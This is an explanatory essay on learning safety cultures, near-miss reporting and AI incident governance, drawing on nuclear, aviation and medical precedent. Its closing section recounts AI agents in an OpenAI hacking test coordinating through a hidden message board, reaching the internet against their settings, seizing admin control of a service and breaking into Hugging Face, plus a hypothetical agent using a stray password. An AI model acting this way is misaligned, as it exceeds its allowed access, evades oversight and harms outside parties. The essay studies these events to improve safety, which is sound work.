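# Open and learning safety cultures for AI and other sectors where safety practice is immature

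## What a learning safety culture is

A learning safety culture is a way of working in which people notice signs of danger, report them without fear, find out why they arose, pass the lesson on and change what they do. The idea developed in nuclear power and aviation, where one accident can kill hundreds of people, so it is dangerous to wait for the next one before learning. AI companies now face a version of the same problem. Their AI agents, which carry out tasks through a series of their own actions, sometimes do things that nobody asked for and that break the limits their operators set.

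An example from aircraft maintenance contains most of the parts of a learning safety culture. A technician has to inspect a fuselage for cracks at night. The work stand that would bring him close to the metal is broken, he can't find strong lights, the shift is short-staffed and the aircraft leaves soon. He walks underneath with a torch and misses a crack. *Achieving a safe culture* (1998), by the psychologist James Reason, uses this scene in a discussion of who deserves the blame. We can add a better ending, in which a colleague spots the crack on a last walk round the aircraft and the technician reports what he did and why. The airline then repairs the stand and buys a second one, and a month later a supervisor goes out at night to check whether both are where they should be.

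The broken stand was a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm. The missed crack was a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. If the aircraft had flown and the fuselage had torn, that would have been an incident, an event that causes harm or breaks a safety limit. AI laws define incidents more narrowly. Safety culture is the set of shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats danger in daily work. In this example, it shows in whether the technician expected to be thanked or dismissed for filing a report. Learning culture is the part of safety culture that led the organisation to act on his report and provide a working stand.

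### Chernobyl and the first definition

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power station, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986 during a test meant to improve safety. The staff were testing whether a turbine still spinning after its steam was cut could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. That August, Soviet experts explained the accident to colleagues in Vienna, and the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), wrote up the meeting. The resulting *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1986), or INSAG-1, put much of the blame on the operators, who had run the reactor at 200 megawatts of heat when the rules forbade continuous running below 700, withdrawn most of the control rods and switched off important safety systems. INSAG-1 concluded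 that formal procedures needed the support of a "nuclear safety culture". It put the phrase in quotation marks, did not define it, and in the next sentence coupled it with "the necessary disciplinary measures".

Five years later, INSAG conceded that it had left the meaning of safety culture open. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), or INSAG-4, defines it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear safety issues get, "as an overriding priority", "the attention warranted by their significance". The IAEA's 2016 wording, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, is nearly the same but covers protection and safety in general. The definition's weakness is that somebody has to decide how significant an issue is. Constance Perin, who studied four nuclear plants, called that decision "the crux of the quandary", as quoted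 by the sociologist Susan Silbey in *Taming Prometheus* (2009).

The practical parts of the 1991 report are the more useful ones, and they already contain much of what later writers call a learning culture. INSAG expected every plant to answer "But this is what we do already", so it added pages of questions that an organisation could use to examine itself. It warned that good practices fail when people carry them out mechanically. Its tone on mistakes had changed a good deal since 1986. Managers should treat an error mainly as "a source of experience". They must still discipline gross negligence, but not in a way that teaches people to hide things. Staff should report even errors that had no apparent consequences. After a significant event, managers should analyse it with the people involved and then make sure that the corrective actions, the specific changes that follow from the analysis,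 happen.

New information also led INSAG to revise its findings on Chernobyl in the IAEA's *INSAG-7*, which gave far more weight to the reactor's design. In a passage quoted in *Much ado about safety culture* (2006), the report traces the accident to deficient safety culture "throughout the Soviet design, operating and regulatory organizations". Secrecy was a large part of that deficiency. Reason cites the Soviet nuclear engineer Medvedev, who described a "conspiracy of silence" in which nuclear stations kept their accidents secret from one another for three and a half decades, so nobody could learn from them. That is probably too sweeping, since in 1986 INSAG had credited the reactor's designers with many improvements drawn from operating experience. Some lessons evidently reached the design offices, but they do not seem to have reached the control room.

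### Reason's four components

James Reason gave the idea its most influential structure in a 1997 book and restated it a year later. He started from the scarcity of accidents. In commercial aviation, he noted, the fatal accident rate had stayed at around one per million departures for 25 years, and at that level the difference between a good year and a bad one is mostly chance. Managers therefore get almost no guidance from accidents and need the "free lessons" that near misses and lesser incidents offer, along with regular checks of the system's condition. Reason used the term "informed culture" for one in which the people who run a system have this knowledge and keep it current, and for practical purposes he equated that with a safe culture.

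*The case for change*, a paper on the wellbeing of aviation workers, lists four cultures that an informed culture depends on: reporting, just, flexible and learning.

In a reporting culture, people report their own slips, including those that nobody else would have found. The technician fills in the form even though his colleague has already caught the crack. James Reason thought this was hard to achieve because people have to confess their mistakes.

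A just culture has an agreed line between honest error, which is not punished, and recklessness, which is. For example, an airline does not punish a technician whose stand was broken, but it disciplines one who had a working stand and good lights and did not bother to use them. James Reason rejected the slogan "no blame". He argued that workers usually know who habitually bends the rules, and that managers who let those people carry on lose the respect of everyone put at risk. In a text on the guidelines *A Roadmap to a Just Culture*, he wrote that aviation organisations that had begun drawing this line judged only about 10 per cent of the actions behind bad events to be culpable.

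In a flexible culture, authority moves to whoever is best placed to deal with the danger, and moves back afterwards. For example, a co-pilot tells the captain to abandon a landing, and the captain does it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, argues that such overrides hold only if the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe. In the landing example, the loss is a late arrival and some extra fuel.

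A learning culture draws the right conclusion from its information and acts on it, as the airline did when it bought the second stand. Barings Bank had the information but did not act on it. Reason recounts that shortly before the bank collapsed, managers in London noticed that tens of millions of pounds were missing from the accounts of their Singapore trading office. The group treasurer later admitted that balancing the books should have come first, but "there was always something else more pressing".

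These four depend on one another in a particular order. An agreed line between blameless and blameworthy acts creates the trust people need to report, and their reports give the organisation the record it needs to learn. This is why Reason (2000), in *Human error*, called a just culture an essential early step. It also means that an organisation can lose a great many reports by punishing one honest reporter.

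### What organisations do with bad news

Ron Westrum, who studied accidents in aviation and health care, sorted organisations into three types by how information moves through them. IT Revolution's *Westrum’s Organizational Model in Tech Orgs* dates the typology to 1988. Pathological organisations run on power and fear. People hoard information or distort it to make themselves look better, and managers punish whoever brings bad news (they "shoot" the messenger in the version that Tom Geraghty's *Westrum’s Organisational Cultural Typologies* reproduces). Bureaucratic organisations run on rules and departmental turf, and they mostly ignore people who bring bad news rather than punish them. Generative organisations put the mission first and train people to bring bad news.

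Training messengers helps make their warnings useful. DORA's *Generative organizational culture* cites Westrum's criteria for good information: it answers a question the receiver needs answered, comes in time, and comes in a form the receiver can use. Even a correct warning is of little use if it reaches the wrong person after the launch.

Real organisations do not always fit one type. Kroll and colleagues recount that the risk department at Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test and found that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings. The department responded by changing core assumptions in its model. Nobody had to punish it for giving a warning, because it had altered the warning itself. About two and a half years later the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank failed. The US air traffic system comes close to the generative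 type. Silbey cites Diane Vaughan's comparison of it with the space agency NASA. Air traffic staff discussed even the most minor mishaps openly and routinely, while NASA's staff did not, and Vaughan thought this made the controllers quicker to sense trouble. The typology describes well how information travels, but whether an organisation's type predicts its accidents is a separate and harder question.

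### What counts as a near miss in AI

Reason's argument implies that learning depends mainly on near misses, so it matters that people who collect AI incidents disagree on whether to count them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in use. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. AIAAIC, another public repository, also includes events that could have caused harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, counts an event as an AI incident only if it leads to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment.

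In October 2026, three US agencies distinguished incidents from near misses differently. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is voluntary guidance for companies that train or test highly capable agents, which the agencies call "super intelligence" agents. It defines a control incident as an occurrence in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. A control near miss is an occurrence that stopped short of this but carried "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of it. If an attacker tricks the agent with planted instructions, the agencies treat the resulting actions as instructed, and so do not regard them as the primary cause of a control incident.

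Suppose an AI agent being tested in a closed computer environment finds a password that an engineer left behind, logs in to a company server outside the test, looks around and does no damage. Under the OECD's definition, this is not an AI incident. The AI Incident Database could list it as near harm if someone outside the company heard of it and thought the harm was near enough. The US agencies would class it as a control incident, and would probably still count it as a near miss if a filter had blocked the login.

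The agencies' line seems the best of these for learning, because a company can often see from its own logs that an agent broke a limit, while harm may come months later, or to someone else, or never. However, the words "significant" and "reasonably foreseeable" leave a lot to the company's judgement. Counting more events also has drawbacks. Sidhu and colleagues note that automated monitors already produce more alerts than people can comfortably check. They also list as unsolved where a near miss ends and an incident begins, and whether a failure that recurs counts once or many times. A company can reasonably record far more than the law requires it to report. At present, though, the problem is too little collection rather than too much. Mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system that does so for AI.

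### From a warning to a changed practice

Between the agent's stray login and a safer test environment lie seven steps.

1. Notice. Somebody has to see the login as a sign of trouble. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that AI failures often resemble ordinary operation, so that people get used to them before they recognise a hazard.
2. Speak up. The engineer who saw it tells a manager, although the launch is next week.
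3. Report outside. The company tells a regulator or some other body that can set the case beside others.
4. Investigate. Someone works out why the password was there, why the agent used it and why no alarm went off.
5. Share. Other developers with similar test environments hear about it soon enough to look at their own.
6. Change. A named person removes stored passwords from every test environment by an agreed date.
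7. Check. Somebody goes back later to see whether the change happened and whether it works.

The NIST, NSA and CISA guidance has five stages instead: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. These cover the handling of one emergency, from the drills beforehand to the public notice afterwards, whereas the seven steps follow the information through a longer process. A failure at any step wastes the work done in the earlier ones. Soviet nuclear engineers had the facts but failed to share them, and Barings had the facts but failed to make changes. INSAG named the strength of an organisation's corrective responses, which belong to the last steps, as an important indicator of its safety culture.

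### The objection that culture is not an instrument

Silbey's review is the best-known attack on the idea that a company can install a safety culture, which the account so far can seem to imply. She distinguishes three ways of talking about safety culture: as attitudes that cause safe behaviour, as something managers engineer through organisational design, and as something that emerges from everything people in an organisation do, including their quarrels. She defends the third view, which treats culture as the setting in which people act, so nobody can manipulate it and count on the result. She criticises Reason, among others, for describing an ideal safety culture as an "engine" that drives a system towards safety whatever its leaders' personalities or commercial worries.

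Her second complaint is that researchers tend to measure culture by asking individuals about their attitudes, which leaves the workers with the least authority responsible for safety. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005 killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP surveyed attitudes at its plants and cited worker fatigue as one root cause. An independent panel replied that managers had caused the fatigue by relying on routine overtime when they could have hired more people. Silbey found an even cruder use of the phrase from 1984, after the gas disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India. A spokesman for American chemical manufacturers pointed to differences in "safety culture" between the United States and other countries. Eight months later a sister plant in West Virginia had a similar accident.

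Kroll and colleagues apply the objection to AI under the heading "Culture is not an operating system". For instance, a company that appoints an official critic may gain only the appearance of scrutiny if the critic lacks independence, information, protection from retaliation or any influence on decisions. They cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. A few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in the cold, and their colleagues heard them, but the launch went ahead.

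Reason wrote that a safety culture is both something an organisation is (its beliefs and values) and something it has (its structures, practices and controls), and that the second is much easier to change. Argument seldom changes adults' beliefs, but "acting and doing, shaped by organizational controls, can lead to thinking and believing". A technician who files three reports, sees three repairs and isn't punished will probably come to trust the reporting system, whatever he thought of it at first.

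The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Silbey objects to managing attitudes but not to using rules and money. Her history of industrial safety includes fire insurers who, to reduce their losses, set up a laboratory to test electrical appliances and founded the first fire departments. Kroll and colleagues likewise want structural incentives that protect people who raise concerns and penalise firms that ignore documented hazards, and they cite the protected reporting systems of aviation and medicine as precedents. The remaining dispute is over whether anyone can predict what efforts to build a safe culture will achieve. Reason believed that organisations could "socially engineer" one through practical, everyday measures, while Silbey holds that the results of any such effort vary widely. She seems to be right about this, and the sensible response is to choose measures whose effects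 people can check.

Kroll and colleagues give the example of site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large internet services running. Leaders agree in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate. If a service exceeds it, the team delays new features until the service is stable again. Leaders can often still overrule the engineers, but this is deliberately made difficult, and they must hold a review afterwards. Setting the budget early lets people argue about speed and reliability before anyone has a deadline to defend.

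## Why learning matters more when safety practice is young

An error budget suits a team that can recognise failures and sees enough of them to count. People in a young sector often can't do either, because they don't yet know the main ways their systems go wrong, and the events they could learn from are rare or go unrecorded. A railway can run for years on rules that earlier generations worked out from accidents. AI companies have inherited few such rules, so they have to discover most of them in their own operations, preferably before an accident happens.

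### The marks of an immature sector

A sector's safety practice is immature when people don't know how its systems fail, have few accidents to count, work with technology that changes quickly, and lack agreed standards or a licensed profession to apply them. AI fits this description, though some areas of AI fit it better than others.

The clearest reason is that many failure modes in a young field are not yet known. In 2018 a self-driving car killed a woman crossing a road at night in Arizona. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) recounts that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never settled whether she was a cyclist, a pedestrian or an unknown object. The person who was supposed to take over was allegedly watching television on her phone. An inspector relying on a century of ordinary car accidents would probably not have known to check for that software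 fault. Failures of general-purpose models are even harder to anticipate. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) points out that new abilities can appear after release and bring new kinds of incident. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have catalogued more than 1,000 risks from AI, but a list that long mostly shows how many risks people can imagine and is not much help in deciding which to check for first.

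AI fits the second mark less well, because harm is not scarce. Wei and Heim mention an AI-assisted scam that took $25.6 million and an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. But people count such events badly. Kris Shrishak, of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, notes that efforts to catalogue AI incidents rely on media reports, so they are likely to miss events that no journalist heard about. Outsiders also rarely know how many times a system ran without trouble, so they can't turn a count of accidents into a rate. There is almost no data on the catastrophes that people fear most from AI.

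*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an outside assessor's accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies adjust their models and the software around them, and users change their habits. The paper calls the standards for working with outside assessors "nascent" and finds that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Some standards are now forming, such as the voluntary US guidance of October 2026 on control incidents. But engineers don't need a licence to train a frontier model, so they answer to their employer and not to a licensing body as well.

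### Why regulators depend on what firms learn

Lawmakers struggle to regulate young sectors because the two usual kinds of safety rule, technology-based and performance-based, assume knowledge that nobody has yet. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they apply. A technology-based rule applies to what the firm does, for example by requiring a certain valve. A performance-based rule applies to the result, for example by capping chimney emissions. A management-based rule applies to planning. It requires the firm to identify its own hazards, decide how to control them, monitor whether the controls work and correct them when they don't.

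Technology rules work well when firms are similar and their methods are stable, because the regulator can then find one solution that suits them all. Performance rules work well when the regulator can measure results easily. When firms vary and results are hard to measure, the regulator can still require firms to plan well, since each firm knows its own processes far better than any inspector could. Coglianese and Lazer argue that the case for management-based rules, which require such planning, is strongest under these conditions.

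US meat inspectors, for example, traditionally looked at carcasses and smelled them, a method known as "poke and sniff" that can't detect microbes. Laboratory tests could, but sometimes only after the meat had left the plant. Plants also differed too much for regulators to require a single method. So in 1996 the Department of Agriculture told meat and poultry firms to identify the points in their own processes where they could control a hazard, set a limit for each point, monitor it, and record what they did whenever they exceeded it. After the Bhopal disaster, regulators took a similar approach to chemical plants, where no laboratory test shows whether people are handling chemicals safely and the accidents regulators want to prevent are already unlikely.

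Coglianese and Crum extend the argument to AI. If a regulator bans developers from using race as a variable, a model can still learn to discriminate from postcodes, which correlate with race. Performance tests suit some narrow uses. Regulators can test an AI-assisted brake like any other brake, but no single test covers a chatbot that people use for homework, legal drafting and company. A related paper, *Regulating Multifunctionality* (2025), argues that liability after the fact is also unlikely to achieve much, because monitoring and enforcement are so difficult. *Leashes, not guardrails* therefore recommends requiring firms to keep managing their own risks, with auditors checking on them. The EU's AI Act already does some of this by requiring a "continuous iterative process" of risk management for high-risk systems.

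However, a firm can plan only for hazards it has found. Coglianese and Crum cite some encouraging studies from other sectors, in which toxic air pollution fell in states that made firms plan to prevent it, and foodborne illness fell after the new food rules. But the early years of those food rules also showed that a planning requirement can turn into paperwork. Coglianese and Lazer report that federal inspectors could visit fish processors only once a year and looked at a single product line, which wasn't running in about half the visits. Three years in, most fish processors still had plans that broke the rules. Meat plants had inspectors on site all the time, but the inspectors could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought they might need five more years to review all the plans, which would be too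 slow for AI because the systems described in the plans would no longer exist by then.

Firms also have a reason not to look too hard for hazards. Hazards that only insiders can find are the easiest for insiders to hide, and Coglianese and Lazer think a firm may see little point in recording a danger that inspectors would miss and that would be expensive to fix. Management-based regulation seems the right choice for AI, but it makes safety depend on firms learning honestly and on regulators learning enough to tell whether firms are doing so.

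### Spaceflight's learning period

US law on commercial human spaceflight instead holds back most passenger-safety rules while the industry gains experience. In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from issuing them for eight years, and it has extended this "learning period" several times. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (updated 17 November 2026), the restriction now runs until 1 January 2028, and Congress may extend it again or let it lapse.

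Despite the restriction, the FAA can set requirements for crew, and operators must tell passengers about the risks in writing. The FAA can also restrict a design or practice that has killed or seriously injured someone, or that contributed to an event with a high risk of death or serious injury.

Supporters of the learning period say that good rules must be based on experience from actual flights. The Alliance for Space Development's *Learning Period and Informed Consent*, an advocacy paper, compares the period to the early, unregulated years of commercial aviation and recommends that regulators ban only practices that have proved unsafe, not ones they imagine to be unsafe. The industry is small. GAO, Congress's audit office, found only seven launch operators that had flown people or planned to before 2026. In April 2025, an industry committee convened by the FAA concluded that the existing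 arrangements were still appropriate.

Critics reply that the industry has not used the time well. Congress expected companies to develop voluntary safety standards, and in 2023 the FAA called their progress "not as advanced as expected". That year the RAND Corporation, a research organisation hired to make an independent assessment, recommended letting the learning period expire. The industry committee answered that standards were developing at about the same slow pace as the industry.

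The critics have the stronger case, mainly because after 22 years nobody has agreed how to tell when the learning is finished. The FAA concedes that its indicators of readiness have no specific, measurable metrics, and in 2025 it terminated its standing industry advisory committee. The law restrains the regulator but makes writing standards voluntary for operators. It may even discourage operators from disclosing near misses, since a disclosure could give the FAA grounds to restrict their designs. The Congressional Research Service warns that a serious accident could push Congress and the FAA into writing rules quickly, whether or not anyone is ready. If lawmakers ever grant AI companies a similar period, they should set a test for when it ends and require the companies to record near misses.

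### What near misses can tell a firm

A young sector that waits for accidents loses many chances to learn. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose an AI agent has a flaw that appears once in every 1,000 runs, perhaps as a login to a server it was never meant to access, and that the flaw causes harm once in every 300 appearances. A firm that runs the agent 10,000 times should expect about 10 near misses and 0.03 accidents. About 97 per cent of such firms would have no accident, and many of them would conclude that their agent was safe.

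The near misses could correct that impression, but only if people report them. If people report 5 per cent of them, the firm will receive an average of 0.5 reports. When events are rare and independent, the chance of seeing none is *e* (about 2.72) raised to the power of minus the expected number, so the chance that the firm receives no reports is *e*^−0.5, or about 61 per cent. If five similar firms share the flaw and pool their reports, the expected number rises to 2.5 and the chance of none drops to about 8 per cent.

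| | One firm | Five firms pooling reports |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Expected near misses | about 10 | about 50 |
| Expected accidents | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Expected reports, at 5% | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Chance of no report at all | 61% | 8% |

One firm could get the same 8 per cent on its own by raising its reporting rate from 5 to 25 per cent. Pooling helps less if the firms have different flaws.

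A reporting rate of 5 per cent is near the bottom of the estimated range for health care. Barach and Small's *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps* (2000) cites estimates that between 50 and 96 per cent of adverse events go unreported. A 2026 survey of 2,200 operating room nurses in China, *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting*, suggests a somewhat higher rate than 5 per cent. About 70 per cent of the nurses had seen at least one near miss in the past year, and 31 per cent of those had formally reported any. The nurses gave their numbers in bands, and taking the middle of each band suggests that they reported roughly a fifth of what they saw. This estimate is rough because it depends on memory and several nurses may have seen the same event. At that rate, the firm in the example would still have about a 14 per cent chance of hearing nothing.

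A clean record is only weak evidence that a firm is safe. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if *n* trials pass without an accident, the true accident rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. This limit is the rate *p* at which a clean run of *n* trials would have only a 5 per cent chance. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives a value of *p* very close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

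After 10,000 clean runs, the firm can rule out only rates above about 1 in 3,300. The true rate in the example is 1 in 300,000, so an agent many times more dangerous could easily have the same clean record. To rule out any higher rate than the true one, the firm would need about 900,000 clean runs, all with the same agent. Every significant update weakens the evidence from earlier runs, so a company that changes its model each month may never build up a long enough record to be informative.

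### Heinrich's ratio and its critics

The 300 in the example matches a number in a well-known industrial safety ratio. H. W. Heinrich, whose *Industrial Accident Prevention* first appeared in 1931, estimated that out of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major or lost-time injury. People usually draw this ratio as a triangle. Many safety managers concluded from it that reducing the small events at the bottom would reduce the serious ones at the top in proportion.

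Other estimates of the ratio vary widely. Barach and Small put near misses at 3 to 300 times as common as adverse events. *Understanding nurses' experiences with near-miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals* quotes a figure of about 7,700 near misses for every serious medical accident. These figures can't all reflect one fixed ratio, and the differences must come partly from what people count as a near miss and what they count as serious.

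Heinrich's own numbers have even weaker support. In *Reviewing Heinrich*, Manuele (2011) looked for the original research and could not find it. He found that the wording changed between editions without explanation. In the first edition all 330 accidents had the same cause, in the second they were similar, and by the third they were of the same kind and involved the same person. According to the fourth edition, the ratio came from a study of more than 5,000 cases. By Heinrich's own proportions, that study would have needed files on over 4,500 accidents that hurt nobody, which few firms in the 1920s would have kept. Manuele also applies the ratio to a builder who steps backwards into an open hole on the tenth floor. Taken literally, the ratio implies that the builder has a ten in eleven chance of being unhurt.

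Many users have also misread the top of the triangle. Heinrich called an injury "major" if it was reported to an insurer or the state compensation commissioner, so most of his major injuries were far from fatal.

The more important criticism for AI is of Heinrich's claim that harmless accidents and major injuries have, on average, the same predominant causes. Manuele disagrees, because in his experience many serious injuries come from unusual combinations of causes that rarely appear in records of small events. He points to US workers' compensation claims, where between 1999 and 2003 claims under $2,000 fell about five times as much as claims over $50,000. In SHP's *Beyond the Safety Triangle* (2013), the researcher Hale observes that a large release of flammable chemicals will on average kill more people than objects dropping from scaffolding, so the causes of major and minor injuries overlap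 very little at that level. A former union safety official quoted in Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* says that some companies that won awards for low injury rates went on to have some of the worst catastrophes of the decade.

The triangle does have some empirical support. In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore (2018) used records from more than 25,000 workplaces and found that lesser incidents were related to the probability of a later death at the same site. This relationship weakened as the incidents became less severe. Whether a triangle appeared depended on how they sorted incidents by severity.

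Much of this quarrel comes from confusing minor accidents with near misses. An investigator can learn little about the risk of a plant explosion from a cut finger, which is a minor accident, but a great deal from a gas leak that happens not to catch fire, which is a near miss. Barach and Small define a near miss as something indistinguishable from a full adverse event in everything but its outcome, so by their definition the two have the same causes. The worked example also assumes that the causes match, since it follows a single flaw.

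Firms should therefore rank near misses by the worst they could plausibly have led to. Manuele allows that frequent accidents may warn of severe ones where a source of high energy is present, such as heavy machinery or live current. In AI, the nearest equivalent to high energy is probably access. An agent that gets a date wrong in a summary and an agent that logs in to a company server with someone else's password may both do no damage, but only the second shows how a much larger accident could happen. A firm that counts them equally, and treats a falling total as success, could be repeating the mistake of the companies with the safety awards.

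### If the first accident is the worst one

One objection to relying on learning is that the first serious accident with an advanced AI system could be catastrophic. An investigation would then come too late to help.

This is a good argument against learning from accidents, but it strengthens the case for learning from near misses. In the worked example, suppose each firm runs its agent until its first report or first accident, and every report leads to an immediate repair. At a 5 per cent reporting rate, a single firm has about a 6 per cent chance of having an accident before it gets a report. If five firms keep their reports to themselves, the chance that at least one has an accident before its own first report is about 28 per cent. If they pool reports and all make the repair, the chance that any of them has an accident before the first shared report is about 6 per cent. Pooling can't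 reduce it further, because five firms together have accidents five times as often as one firm, as well as reports. Only a higher reporting rate can, and at 25 per cent the chance is a little over 1 per cent.

Even 1 per cent is far too high if the accident would kill thousands of people, and real firms do not fix things immediately. Some disasters may also arrive with no recognisable near miss. So the objection is partly right. Where one event would be intolerable, developers need limits that are in place before they have any experience, such as tests that a model must pass before release and uses that the law forbids. Coglianese and Crum accept that fixed rules can be combined with flexible ones where a risk is well specified, as when a chatbot must respond to a request for self-harm instructions with details of a crisis line. Developers can then use near misses to help check whether the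 limits are holding. Fear of a single catastrophe can also make firms more willing to report, as it did in the US nuclear industry after the Three Mile Island accident.

### Openness where there is least reason for it

The other, harder objection is that young sectors need candour the most but have the worst conditions for it. Their firms are racing one another, their standards are too vague to show that a firm behaved reasonably, and nobody has yet earned the trust of the people who would have to report. Barach and Small list the usual barriers to reporting as extra work, scepticism, lack of trust, fear of reprisals, and reporting systems that achieve nothing. Organisations also fear lawsuits and bad publicity. Brundage and colleagues observe that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on their private information.

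Waiting for the sector to mature wouldn't solve these problems. Medicine has long been a licensed profession, yet it lagged behind other industries in setting up reporting systems. Trust can also decline in an old sector. Barach and Small note that reporting in aviation has dropped noticeably when trust between the parties weakened. Candour seems to depend less on a sector's age than on what happens to people who report and whether anything changes as a result, and a young sector can start work on both.

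Barach and Small suggest that a new reporting system may need to accept anonymous reports until people trust it and see practical results. But analysts can't ask an anonymous reporter follow-up questions. This limitation is likely to matter most in a field like AI, where a failure may be unlike any seen before and the first report is unlikely to include everything an investigator needs.

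## Noticing warning signs before an accident

People can report a warning sign only if they recognise it as one. After an accident, the signs tend to look obvious, and it often turns out that several people had each seen part of the problem. The sociologists Barry Turner and Diane Vaughan offered the best-known explanations of why accidents so often happen despite such warnings.

### Incubation and normalisation

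In a 1976 paper, Turner examined the public inquiries into three disasters. One was at Aberfan in Wales, where a heap of coal mine waste slid onto a school in 1966 and killed 144 people. Turner concluded that all three had been "incubating for a number of years". During this incubation period, events that don't fit people's beliefs about what is dangerous build up without anyone noticing or understanding them. Then something sets off the disaster, and everyone can see how the earlier events were connected.

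*Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, sets out his four reasons why people overlook warning signs. The first is that their assumptions blind them. They may concentrate on a "decoy", a problem that hides a bigger one, or dismiss complaints because they come from outsiders. Three years before the Aberfan disaster, local officials had written to the coal board about the danger to the school. The second is that people can't put the information together, because the situation is complex and the facts are scattered. The third is that safety rules are sometimes out of date or little known, so nobody minds when people break them. The fourth is that people are often reluctant to fear the worst. Turner thought some of this blindness was part of any organisation, because organisations get their decision-makers to work together partly by persuading them to "neglect the same kinds of consideration".

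Vaughan's idea of the normalisation of deviance describes how people get used to warnings they see repeatedly. When somebody breaks a safety limit and nothing bad happens, the next breach seems acceptable, and a slightly larger one then looks like a small step. NASA, for example, kept flying the space shuttle after hot gas had damaged its booster seals on earlier flights, until a failed seal destroyed Challenger and killed its crew of seven.

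The two problems need different remedies. If the warnings are scattered, somebody has to collect them. But collecting them doesn't help much if everyone who reads them already thinks they are normal. The organisation then needs either a limit that it wrote down before it got used to the breaches, or an outsider who hasn't got used to them.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured how well the agents could find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so the result would reflect their full ability. According to a technical report OpenAI published in August, its staff had seen parts of the problem three times before.

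In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents that were supposed to work separately left notes for one another. The team also saw agents access the internet when their instructions or settings did not allow it. This would probably already have counted as a control incident under the definition that US agencies published in October.

On 27 June, a security monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced the activity to agents in a cybersecurity test and found that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

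Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded and disabled an internal service. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, and responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, cut off the agents' access and closed the weaknesses they had found. But the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered that the agents were communicating. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Rebuilding the service had incidentally wiped the message board, but by 8 July the agents had made a new one and regained access to the internet.

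The agents got into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July another alert, about odd activity inside OpenAI, started an investigation, which connected the two events the next day. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

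Turner's account fits this well. When the leaders of the July response began work, they did not know about the message board, though someone at OpenAI had known about it for more than five weeks. The outage was a good decoy because it was urgent and had a definite technical solution, and once staff had fixed it, the matter looked closed. OpenAI adds that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its usual categories of safety or security incident. A security engineer could have seen a weakness to patch, while an alignment researcher, who studies whether models do what their developers intend, would have seen agents cooperating to get round their limits.

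Something like Vaughan's normalisation may help explain the decision of 27 June. The test required agents to look for weaknesses, so staff could easily have seen probing a network as part of the task. That is a guess about what the staff were thinking, but any company that tests hacking ability will have the same difficulty telling a warning from a normal result.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that weaknesses in escalating early signs contributed to the incident, and that some of those signs "should have triggered an earlier response". The accompanying technical report says only that they "could have" done so.

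The company is now writing rules that assign each kind of behaviour a level of severity and a required response. The behaviours include attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, whether a monitor or an employee notices them. The rules will also set out which teams must take part, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out as they work. It had such monitors before the incident but did not run them on these tests. The monitors now page staff at any hour about the most severe alerts. If responders can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page.

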